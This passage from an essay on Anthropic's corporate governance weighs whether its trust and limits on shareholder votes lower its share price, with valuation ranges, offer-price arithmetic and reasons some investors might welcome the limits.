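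Rolfes's own estimates show how little agreement there was about the rest of the business. His central range for Anthropic's fair value was $550 billion to $875 billion, but he estimated $180 billion to $290 billion if margins were poor and up to $1.65 trillion if everything went well. These ranges depend on margins and revenue in 2030, and an investor with a moderately different view of either would be willing to pay far more or less than 5% extra.

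The cost to Anthropic would have been much smaller than $48 billion, because the company loses money only on the shares it sells. At a 5% discount, it would have given up about $6.2 billion on the two November sales, which brought in $117.6 billion. Buyers in those sales had gained about $20 billion by the end of the first day of trading, so setting the offer price too low may have cost Anthropic more than its governance did.

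The best future test would be a sudden change in the limits while the shares are trading. If a court struck down the trust, for example, economists could compare the change in Anthropic's share price that day with the changes at other AI companies. They could detect only a large effect. The shares rose 15.9% on 30 November alone, so a 5% change caused by a ruling would be hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. A ruling would also change investors' expectations about employees, customers and the government, so the price change would not measure the value of votes alone.

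### Investors who may want the limits

Expecting a discount also means assuming that investors dislike the limits, but some probably like them. Several early investors cared about the risks of AI before Anthropic existed. *Neela Hummel on Anthropic* (How Is Incorruptible Going?, 2026) quotes Hummel, who runs a wealth management firm, welcoming the "separation of two roles we usually conflate", which she calls economics and stewardship. An adviser with that view might recommend the stock partly because of the trust.

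Investors who care only about money can also benefit when other stockholders have no vote. If Google and Amazon had votes, they might use them to win better cloud contracts or discourage products that compete with their own. A pension fund that owns Anthropic stock would bear part of that cost and get none of the benefit, so it might pay more for its shares because Google and Amazon, the two largest outside stockholders, have no vote.

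The limits may also help Anthropic sell Claude and hire researchers. Many investors wanted a settlement with the Pentagon, but Anthropic's refusal of its terms attracted customers. If customers trust the company more because investors cannot easily change its policies, limits that reduce profits in one decision could increase them in another.

Large investors have a further reason to value caution, because they own stock in thousands of other companies. A fund might hold $2 in Anthropic for every $98 in other investments. A safety rule that cut Anthropic's value by 5% would cost the fund 10 cents. If an AI disaster would wipe out 20% of its other investments, or $19.60, the fund would break even if the rule lowered the chance of that disaster by about half a percentage point. Such a fund could reasonably pay full price for Anthropic stock if it expected the trust to reduce both the company's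 profits and the danger.
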